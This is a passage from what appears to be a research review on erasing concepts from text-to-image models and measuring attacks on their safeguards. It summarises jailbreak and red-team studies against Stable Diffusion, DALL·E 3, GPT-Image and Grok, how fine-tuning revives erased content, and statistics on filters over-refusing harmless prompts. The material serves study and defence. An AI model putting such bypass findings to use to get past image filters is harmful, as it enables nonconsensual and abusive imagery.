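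Lu and colleagues tried a different kind of editing, in which the model fills a hole cut into a picture of the erased concept. They used the CLIP score, multiplied here by 100, to measure how well the filled area matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. When STEREO was asked for the concept by name, it scored 19.6, and a classifier never recognised the concept in those images. So the surrounding picture brought back some of the concept in every model, though much less in STEREO than in UCE. A classifier recognised the concept in over 60% of the whole pictures for every method, but those pictures still contained the untouched part of the original.

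### Harmless training that revives a concept

Developers usually fine-tune a published model, training it further on a smaller dataset to add a style or improve quality. This further training can bring back an erased concept.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on material chosen at random from the same domain rather than to provoke a failure. After erasing a set of celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that showed the erased content.

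| Method | Celebrities, before | After fine-tuning | Unsafe content, before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | model unusable | n/a |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

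Unsafe content here means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, so this is one of the few experiments that go beyond nudity. UCE appears to be the most stable method, but it had removed little of this content to begin with. Its rate of unsafe images was already 64.9% before fine-tuning, on a test that used only prompts labelled at least 70% likely to yield an inappropriate image. MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with some training, is the only method that both removed much of the unsafe content and kept most of it out.

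Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists revival because its edits to the cross-attention layers map the concept directly to a more general one, such as a named celebrity to "a person". They also found that, after fine-tuning, some models drew an erased object when asked for something else, for example a car instead of an airplane. A developer who tested only the erased names would miss this.

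Why would training on unrelated pictures undo an erasure? Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise. Let $C$ be the set of directions that the erasure removed. They derive two lower bounds:

$$\|P_C\nabla L\|\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \|P_C\Delta W\|\ge\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\alpha_t)}$$

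$P_C$ picks out the part of a change that lies in the erased directions, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $\Delta W$ is the resulting change in the matrix. $\gamma$ is the overlap between the erased directions and those that fine-tuning uses, and is unrelated to the constant in Adaptive Noise Sampling. A larger $\alpha_t$ means a cleaner training image. $\lambda$ is the greatest variance of the new pictures along the erased directions.

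With an overlap of 0.04 and a fairly clean image ($\alpha_t$ = 0.9), the gradient in the erased directions is at least 0.13. The weights move by at least 0.13 if the new pictures vary a lot in those directions ($\lambda$ = 1), and by at least 0.67 if they vary little ($\lambda$ = 0.1). So a small overlap can produce a large change when the new pictures contain little information about the erased concept.

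Both bounds fall to zero if even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap for any of those directions. The bounds also concern how far the weights move, and a weight can move far without returning to its old value. The theory covers only linear models so far, so the experiments are better evidence of revival.

None of the seven methods includes adversarial training against prompts, so it is unknown whether AdvUnlearn or STEREO would resist fine-tuning better. There is no strong reason to expect that they would, because their searches change the input, while fine-tuning changes the weights. A correction that holds for many inputs may still depend on small weight changes that are easily reversed.

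Two defences target this failure. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a relearning attack can reverse leading unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. It proposes DiMUM, a method based on memorisation, which it reports is more resistant. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) hardens models from which another method has already erased a concept. It uses prompts for visually similar concepts to identify the parameter updates most likely to bring the erased one back, then projects the fine-tuning gradient to avoid those updates. This choice of prompts fits the paper's explanation that erased concepts return through related concepts left in the model.

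If the projection has to run during the later fine-tuning, it can prevent someone from removing the safeguard by accident but not on purpose, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune without it. It would still be useful, since Suriyakumar and colleagues studied accidental removal. They also ask, but do not answer, who is responsible when a customer's well-meant update removes a developer's safeguard.

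### Safeguards that weaken each other

Adding a second safeguard to cover the many gaps in the first can backfire, as Shin and colleagues' experiments with DUO and steering show. Steering relies on words that an unlearned model no longer responds to.

Their complete results are more mixed than their paper's title implies. They tested SLD and SAFREE at four strengths of unlearning, for nudity and for violence, for 16 combinations in total. Steering increased the share of safe images in 11 of them, made no difference in one and reduced it in four. In the worst case for violence, SAFREE lowered the share from 60.7% to 54.0%.

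Some of the gains also came with little loss of similarity to the original model's images. At a moderate strength of unlearning, SLD raised the share of safe images in the violence test from 61.3% to 76.0%, while similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Stronger unlearning without SLD reached almost the same level of safety, 75.3%, but similarity fell to 0.63. The two safeguards therefore conflict at some settings but not others, and a developer can't predict the combined result from how each performs alone.

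Shin and colleagues fix the conflict with a technique that also defeats many erasures. They learn an embedding that still makes the unlearned model produce the harmful content, and give it to the steering method in place of the words. For the most lightly unlearned model, SLD with words raised the share of safe images in the nudity test from 44.2% to 48.4%. With the learned embedding, the share reached 93.7%, while similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

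The approach needs a collection of harmful images and, strictly speaking, a new embedding for each model, although one embedding also worked well on other versions of the same unlearned model. These tests used a fixed list of prompts, so nobody yet knows how well the combination would resist an attacker who can adapt to both parts.

Other combinations of methods seem compatible. *SafeRedir* reports better robustness when its method is added to existing ones, both on ordinary I2P prompts and on attack prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The existing methods tested include AdvUnlearn and Receler.

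### Is the concept gone, or only hidden?

All these revivals suggest that erasure may only block the usual route to a concept and never remove it. Lu and colleagues propose two testable descriptions of what erasure does. Under avoidance, training diverts the model from the concept when a prompt asks for it, but the model can still generate it. Under destruction, the model has become unlikely to generate the concept from any input.

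They compared methods from both ends of the range. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the original's weights. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in four tests, with unrelated concepts in the last column. In the completion test, the original model runs the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. The noise test adds extra noise throughout and keeps the best of several attempts.

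| Method | Plain name | Learned embedding | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
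| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

When the prompt uses the concept's plain name, all seven methods look successful. UCE and both versions of ESD fail all the other tests, while gradient ascent passes them all. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of the erasure, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to replace the concept with one consistent substitute, while ESD produced a variety of unrelated pictures, much as a model does without a prompt. We would expect this if ESD interferes with the prompt's guidance and gradient ascent damages the concept itself.

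*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) adds evidence that concepts are hidden rather than erased. It argues that if a model had really lost a concept, no plausible starting noise should lead to a good picture of it. It found such noise across many methods and categories, and concludes that earlier methods did not truly erase anything. However, starting noise can look statistically ordinary and still turn up very rarely. The experiments of Komaei Koma and colleagues better show how often random noise produces the concept.

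Several of these tests share a weakness because the tester supplies information about the concept. Zhang and colleagues note that learning a new embedding is a method for representing objects a model has never encountered. When it brings back a church, the information about churches may have come from the sample pictures. Likewise, a picture begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a church, which any competent denoiser could finish.

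Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures avoids this problem. Other people's portraits don't contain the erased celebrity's face, so if that face returns after fine-tuning on them, the information must still have been in the weights. With ESD, EraseDiff and ScissorHands, celebrities went from mostly erased to mostly restored, which is strong evidence that these methods hid the concept rather than removed it. The evidence is weaker for unsafe content, because pictures of almost anything may share elements with a category as broad as violence.

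The evidence for real removal is weaker and comes mostly from gradient ascent and STEREO. Both methods badly damaged unrelated concepts, so they may be partly what Yin and colleagues call "trivially robust". Lu and colleagues also report cases in which added noise made these models generate a church again after stronger attacks had failed.

A clean test of whether an erased model keeps hidden knowledge of a concept would need a comparison model that never learned it. One could train two copies of a small generator, one on a full collection of pictures and one on the same collection without churches, erase churches from the first, and then teach churches to both from the same few pictures. If the erased model learned faster, it must have kept some knowledge of churches. If both learned at the same speed and performed alike on Lu and colleagues' tests, there would be little evidence of hidden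 knowledge. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion, training the second copy would be very expensive, which may be why researchers usually compare the erased model with the unedited original. Violence, which Lu and colleagues left out of their study, would be harder to test than churches because someone would first have to decide which pictures to remove.

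## How is resistance measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Researchers who report an attack success rate (ASR) disagree about what counts as an attempt and who decides whether it succeeded. These choices can change the rate more than replacing a mediocre defence with a good one would.

### Attempts, images and luck

Suppose every image from a model has a 2.5% chance of breaking the rules. A team that generates one image per prompt will report an ASR of about 2.5%. Another team generates three images per prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them breaks the rules. If the three images are independent, it will report

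$$1-(1-0.025)^3\approx 0.073$$

or 7.3%, for the same model. In practice some prompts fail much more often than others, so the second team's figure would fall somewhere between 2.5% and 7.3%. Both figures are correct, one for a user who tries once and the other for a user who tries three times, but they are not comparable.

Small tests add luck. AdvUnlearn's 21.13% corresponds to 30 successes if the test had 142 prompts, the number that Yin and colleagues give. A different 142 prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval estimates how different:

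$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For AdvUnlearn, with 30 successes in 142, the interval runs from about 15% to 29%. For S-GRACE, whose 12.68% would be 18 successes in 142, it runs from 8% to 19%. The intervals overlap, so S-GRACE's lead may be partly due to chance, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison could tell. The object tests are even less certain. AdvUnlearn's 4% for tench is two successes in 50, which gives an interval from 1% to 13%. The drop from ESD's 73.24% to AdvUnlearn's 21.13%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

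The interval covers only luck in the choice of prompts. It does not allow for a weak attack or a judge that makes mistakes.

### What the test prompts contain

Many teams report results "on I2P" but use different sets of its prompts. Gandikota and colleagues ran the whole collection, Suriyakumar and colleagues ran only the prompts most likely to yield an inappropriate image, and the tests with 142 prompts use prompts selected for nudity. The same model will look much safer on the full collection than on either selection.

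The labels are also doubtful. Jin, Weng and colleagues had annotators relabel the whole collection for *JailbreakDiffBench*. The annotators considered 36.3% of the prompts harmless or irrelevant to safety, and assigned another 35.1% to copyright infringement, a category the original labels lack. They labelled only 122 prompts (2.6%) as sexual, compared with 17.7% under the original labels.

I2P is still useful, because the new labels describe the prompts, not the images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated exposed body parts for 796 of these prompts, over six times the number that the annotators labelled sexual. I2P is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model produces nudity that the user didn't request, but a much weaker test of how it responds when the user does request it.

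Jin and colleagues built a larger benchmark from 10,000 harmless prompts by real users, 3,750 harmful prompts from seven sources, and 2,000 ready-made attack prompts. They used these to test filters, and then used 400 harmful prompts to test attacks on complete systems, with one filter before the generator and another after it. For each attack they recorded how often it got past both filters and, separately, how often it produced a harmful image. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

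| Attack | Got past both filters | Harmful image, according to GPT-4o | Harmful image, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |

DACA is eight times as effective as SneakyPrompt by the first column, but the two are nearly equal by the last. An attack can get past a filter by removing whatever made the request forbidden, which also makes the picture harmless. If a paper reports only the bypass rate, most of the bypasses may have produced harmless pictures.

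GPT-4o's verdicts look very close to the human ones here, but the human figure never exceeds GPT-4o's for any attack or model, as we would expect if the annotators reviewed only the images GPT-4o had flagged. In that case, they removed its false alarms but could not find the harmful images it missed.

### Who decides that an image is explicit

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual judges with human labels. It is a preprint, released in September by researchers at White Circle, an AI security company. Members of the team labelled about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit, and only the explicit ones counted as violations. The images came from commercial services, including OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana models.

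A judge can flag images that aren't explicit or miss ones that are, so it needs two scores. Precision is the share of the images it flags that people also consider explicit. Recall is the share of explicit images that it flags. The table gives precision and then recall for nudity.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% | 60% / 12% |
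| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% | 19% / 88% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% | 23% / 27% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 80% / 19% | 22% / 9% | 16% / 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% | 51% / 73% |

The DALL·E 3 column is based on 189 images, of which people considered 53 explicit, or 28%. The precision and recall figures imply that NudeNet flagged about six of the 189, Gemini about 55 and InternVL2 about 120. Three teams that each relied on one of these models would have reported rates of 3%, 29% and 63% for the same images. Gemini's total is close to the human one partly because its false alarms (about 18) offset its misses (about 16).

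Results on concept erasure often depend on NudeNet, which Gandikota and colleagues, among others, used to count nude images. These counts probably miss less nudity than NudeNet's recall of 5% to 24% suggests, because that recall was measured on images that had slipped past a commercial filter, which are hard cases. NudeNet caught 55% on Leonardo.ai, a much more permissive service, and should do better still on the unfiltered output of Stable Diffusion. But the nudity that remains after erasure may be less blatant. If so, NudeNet misses a larger share of it in the edited model's output, and the erasure looks more effective than it is.

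Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of explicit images and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the images are explicit, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are explicit, just 15% of its flags are correct. As a model becomes safer, false alarms make up more of its measured ASR, so it becomes more important for a person to check the flagged images.

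An automated attack that optimizes for the judge's score learns to produce images that the judge mistakes for violations. The judge therefore errs more often on these images than on ordinary ones.

### The cutoff, and the people behind the labels

Gemini gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher decides how high a score counts as a violation. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried several cutoffs on 582 images, 37% of which people had labelled explicit. The last column is calculated from the other two.

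| Cutoff | Precision | Recall | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 39% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 33% | 13% |

The team used a cutoff of 0.7 and then had people check the flagged images. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 would reduce the reported rate by two thirds for the same set of images.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242 of the 582 images, and counting those refusals as "safe" would have considerably lowered the measured attack success rate (ASR). Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 30% of the explicit images at a cutoff of 0.7. Six other models assessed nearly all of the images and agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 75% to 84% of them.

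Judges are also less reliable when the surroundings in a picture change. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, generated 36,000 prohibited images in varied settings and found that classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. They built the collection to study this weakness, so the rates may not hold for ordinary traffic. The finding affects both filtering and testing, because the same classifiers are used for both. If the tester's judge is the same model as the service's filter, it will count every image that gets through as safe, and the measured ASR will be close to zero however many explicit images users receive.

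Human labels are not a perfect standard either. Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected from chance. If raters agree on 70% of pairs of labels and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.5. The White Circle team reached 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. These were colleagues who had received little guidance, and more diverse raters might well agree less. When Gemini's precision for hateful images comes out at 47%, some of its "errors" are cases on which the people disagreed too.

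### Earlier attacks, scored again

Published success rates against DALL·E 3 had reached 85.71% for a method called FGPI and 31.33% for one called RPG-RT. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran both methods and an older one, and scored the same output twice.

| Method | System attacked | Success by the method's own judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | open model with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
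| FGPI | open model with a lenient filter | 73.3% of prompts | 6.7% of prompts |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 52% of prompts | 0.3% of images |

The last row makes the fall look larger than it was because one figure is a share of prompts and the other is a share of images. RPG-RT made 30 attempts for each of 33 starting prompts. If one flagged image is enough for a prompt to count, and every attempt has the same independent chance of being flagged, then 52% of prompts corresponds to about 2.4% of images. The calibrated judge accepted three of the 990 images, which came from at most three prompts, or 9%. The correction is still large when measured in the same units, since success fell from 52% to at most 9% of prompts, or from roughly 2.4% to 0.3% of images.

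Three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when the team reproduced them on open models, but 0% of the time on DALL·E 3. Calibration doesn't explain this drop, because they scored 0% under their own judges as well as under human review. The more likely explanation is that a commercial service with several filters is harder to attack than an open model, and that its owner has had time to block published attacks.

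Imperfect reproduction may also have lowered the success rates White Circle measured. FGPI's developers had released no usable code, so White Circle worked from the paper's description. The original prompts for PGJ were unavailable, and the language model it relied on now refuses the task. White Circle also had an interest in these methods failing, because it was comparing them with its own. There is good evidence that weak judges inflated earlier figures, but some of the earlier successes may have been real.

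### White Circle's own figures

The company's attack ran in two stages, an exploratory one and a second that reused what had worked best. Each prompt produced three images and counted as a success if at least one was explicit. These are the results for nudity:

| Product | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, Gemini's verdict | Second stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
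| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not run | not run |

The widely quoted 13% is the rate for an older OpenAI model, after the attacker had used 2,500 images to find out what works. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes it to ChatGPT in the headline, but the rate for the newer model, GPT-Image-2, was 3.27%.

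The study gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The second stage used up to 1,500 images per product, or about 500 prompts. A sample of that size would put DALL·E 3 between 11% and 17% and GPT-Image-2 between 2% and 5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many prompts shared the same approach and tended to succeed or fail together. The confirmed rates may also be too low, because Gemini picked out the images for people to check, and it misses some explicit ones.

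For other kinds of harm, Gemini flagged too many images for the team to review them all, so they labelled a sample. They multiplied the attack success rate based on Gemini's flags by Gemini's precision on that sample. For graphic violence from Nano Banana 2, for instance, 54.9% × 0.38 gives 20.9%.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% (checked in full) | 47.0% | 11.2% |
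| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These are rough estimates. The 60% precision for hateful images from GPT-Image-2 came from one person's labels on 30 flagged images. With so few labels, the true precision could be from 42% to 75%, which would put the success rate between 22% and 39%. Multiplying by precision can also understate the success rate, because precision applies to single images, whereas a prompt with three flagged images needs only one real violation to count as a success. Even so, GPT-Image-2 appears to resist requests for nudity much better than requests for hateful or violent pictures, and a test confined to nudity would not have shown this difference.

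In October 2026, EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reported that the attack succeeded more often against newer models. Its success rate was 20.7% against Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. If the new tests were about as large as the old ones, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which draws on Ars Technica, gives two explanations that White Circle considers possible but has not demonstrated: more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more work into capability than into protection.

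The OpenAI figure does not cover Sunburst, which OpenAI released alongside Flare, or the successor, version 2.6.

Xie and colleagues report a much higher rate for DALL·E 3 than White Circle does. Their rewritten prompts raised the chance of a prohibited image from 0 to over 50%. Their attack may be stronger, their judge more lenient or their starting prompts easier, but we can't tell which from the two figures because the teams ran different tests. According to Infobae, Kharlapenko said the field has no agreed minimum standards for such measurements. White Circle, a security company, could profit from the independent tests it wants governments to require, but its own study supports the complaint about standards.

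### Harmless requests that get blocked

A service could achieve an ASR of zero by refusing every request, so reports of ASR should also include the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Jin and colleagues measured this share for prompt filters with their 10,000 harmless prompts.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 15.6% | 1.6% |
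| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o, shown examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4o caught the largest share of harmful prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Showing it a few labelled examples roughly halved the false alarms and lowered the detection rate by only four percentage points.

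Small differences in the last column matter a lot in practice, because most requests are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, then at these rates GPT-4o-mini would stop 84 of the harmful ones and about 1,360 harmless ones, so 94% of the requests it stopped would be harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool would stop 44 harmful requests and about 14 harmless ones. Which is better depends on how much damage a missed request does, and reasonable people will disagree about that for most categories.

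Checking the finished image produced fewer false alarms. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of harmful images and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless ones. The moderation tools again flagged few images. Azure's caught 21.4% of the harmful images and OpenAI's only 4.0%, and both wrongly flagged well under 1% of the harmless ones.

The harmless prompts in this benchmark are a sample of ordinary requests, but over-refusal mainly affects requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a diagram for a breast-cancer leaflet or a battlefield scene for a history lesson. A filter that blocks 0.1% of ordinary prompts could block a large share of these, so a proper test would have to collect and report them separately.

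A model with an erased concept draws something else instead of refusing, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals of harmless prompts. Evaluators therefore have to look at the pictures, especially those of concepts close to the erased one.

### What testers may not generate

Developers usually measure an attack success rate (ASR) by attacking the model and counting the prohibited images it produces. A developer who tested for sexual images of children this way would risk prosecution in Britain and many other countries, where such images are illegal even if they are computer-generated.

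The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that count as such material under British law. That is about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Watson. The foundation wants developers to build protection into image generators and test new models thoroughly before release.

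Developers can gather indirect evidence by testing separately whether a model draws nude adults and whether it draws children, but a model that passes both tests may still combine the two subjects. Removing one of the subjects is safer, and researchers can use a lawful stand-in to check how well the removal worked. For example, they might filter children out of the training data and then count how often an attacker can still obtain a picture of a child wearing glasses. This tests whether the filtering holds, but not how a model trained on both children and nudity would respond to an illegal request.

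In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test directly whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Outsiders would find the results unusually hard to verify, because they could not lawfully look at the images or repeat the test.

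## How well do the safeguards of public image services hold?

Outside testers of a public image service see only the pictures it returns and the requests it refuses. If a risky prompt produces a harmless picture, they can't tell whether the developer trained the model to resist, the developer filtered its training data, or the result was chance. They depend on what the developer publishes to learn more.

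### What developers disclose

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 describes in some detail the language model that checks requests and the monitor that checks inputs and finished pictures, but it covers the generator's training in one paragraph. OpenAI also adds metadata and an invisible watermark, which help people recognise a generated picture but don't stop anyone from making it.

The card describes retraining the monitor to address problems that came up in feedback, but does not mention adversarial training of the generator. The retraining resembles adversarial training in that the failures of one version become training material for the next, but it leaves the generator unchanged. OpenAI may well also train the generator to resist harmful prompts. Such training could explain why most of the hateful prompts in its tests led to safe images, but so could filtered training data or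 weak test prompts.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes built-in filters for business customers that help to block harmful output, and asks customers to test the models for their own uses. These filters don't show how Google trained Imagen. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, published Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour. A system prompt can also act as a safeguard, though it involves no training. Grok's system prompt is now an issue in a lawsuit.

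A company that hosts its own model has good reasons to prefer filters. It can change a filter without modifying the generator, while AdvUnlearn takes most of a day to remove one concept from a fairly small model and makes the model follow harmless prompts less closely. Adversarial training would still be useful for requests that the filters miss.

### OpenAI's tests of its own system

When OpenAI ran its adversarial prompts through the whole system, a forbidden picture got through for 1.64% of them with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Images 2.5 Flare and 1.09% with Images 2.5 Sunburst. The rates by category were:

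| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Other (such as religious figures) | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |

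The apparent fourfold improvement in the sexual category from Images 2.0 to Sunburst could be a drop from four forbidden pictures to one. Those are the counts if the test used 193 prompts, the smallest number that fits all the percentages in this category. The card doesn't give the actual number.

OpenAI checked such differences with McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and ignores every prompt on which they agree. If the models were equally safe, each remaining prompt would be equally likely to favour either one. When $b$ prompts all favour the new model, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

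$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b}$$

If three prompts changed from unsafe to safe and none changed the other way, $p$ is 0.25, so chance could easily explain the improvement. It would take six such prompts to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown to users had a $p$ below that threshold. Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 in seven of the nine categories, which suggests some progress, but the test was too small to establish it.

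The zeros for extremism are even less informative. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 7% would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 39.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often the filters fail when they are needed. Leaving out the prompts that led to safe pictures, the share that the filters missed is

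$$m=\frac{\text{shown}}{\text{blocked}+\text{shown}}$$

Sunburst's estimated miss rate is 0.52 / (89.1 + 0.52), or about 0.6%, for sexual content and 2.86 / (10.2 + 2.86), or about 22%, for wrongdoing. The true rates may be higher, because some of the blocked requests might have led to safe pictures. One possible reason for the gap is that nudity is visible in the finished picture, while a picture that helps someone commit fraud can look ordinary.

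OpenAI uses one monitor to check both the input and the finished picture, which also limits how many additional violations the second check can catch. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1% if their errors were unrelated, but up to 10% if they tended to miss the same violations.

The prompts in OpenAI's test were also fixed in advance, while a determined user can adapt theirs. For nudity, White Circle's adaptive attack on GPT-Image-2 succeeded for 3.27% of prompts, close to OpenAI's figure of 2.07% for Images 2.0. For hate, White Circle's estimate was 31%, compared with OpenAI's 0.36%. A stronger attack may explain part of that gap, as may different ideas of what is hateful, since White Circle's own raters agreed with one another less on hate than on any other category.

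None of these rates apply to everyday use. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that users were making about four billion images a week when OpenAI launched version 2.6 on 4 November. If one request in 10,000 is as difficult as OpenAI's test prompts, and 1% of those get through, the service would produce 4,000 forbidden images a week. That total depends equally on the share of difficult requests and the share that get through, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the share of difficult requests.

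### Harmful pictures without a harmful request

In June 2026 Mindgard, an AI security company, reported that ChatGPT had produced harmful images without being explicitly asked for them. OpenAI issued a fix, which Mindgard's researchers said was incomplete.

The first check mostly can't prevent this kind of failure, because the request's wording contains little that a language model could recognise as a violation. Protection then depends on the generator itself and the check on the finished picture. Gandikota and colleagues had seen the same problem arise by accident in Stable Diffusion, where innocuous prompts sometimes produced nudity.

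We would expect an incomplete repair if a developer blocks the reported request but similar ones still work. Adversarial training tries to avoid this by searching for a new attack after every correction. The Mindgard finding shows only that the service could be made to produce such pictures and that the first repair didn't fully prevent it, not how often ordinary users would come across them.

A month later Mindgard reported a weakness in Grok. When Axios tried the attack, Grok repeatedly refused, according to *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, since if an attack works 5% of the time, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 60% of the time.

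In a study of political images, safeguards stopped every direct request, but indirect requests succeeded up to 86% of the time. An added defence cut that rate to 11%.

### Grok, from December 2025 to November 2026

Grok is built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In the summer of 2025, its image and video generator began offering a "spicy" mode for sexual material. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described the mode and reported that the generator had few guardrails. Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit that xAI made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025.

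Image editing made real people much easier to target. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* refers to numerous news reports of users taking ordinary photographs of women and children from the internet and using Grok to "undress" the people in them. The photograph already shows what the person looks like, so removing that person's name from the model would not help.

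The most widely cited estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*, the group estimated that Grok generated and posted millions of sexualised images on X between December 2025 and January 2026, including more than 20,000 depicting children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit nudity studied in most research on erasure. Even if the estimate were several times too high, the number of images would still be very large.

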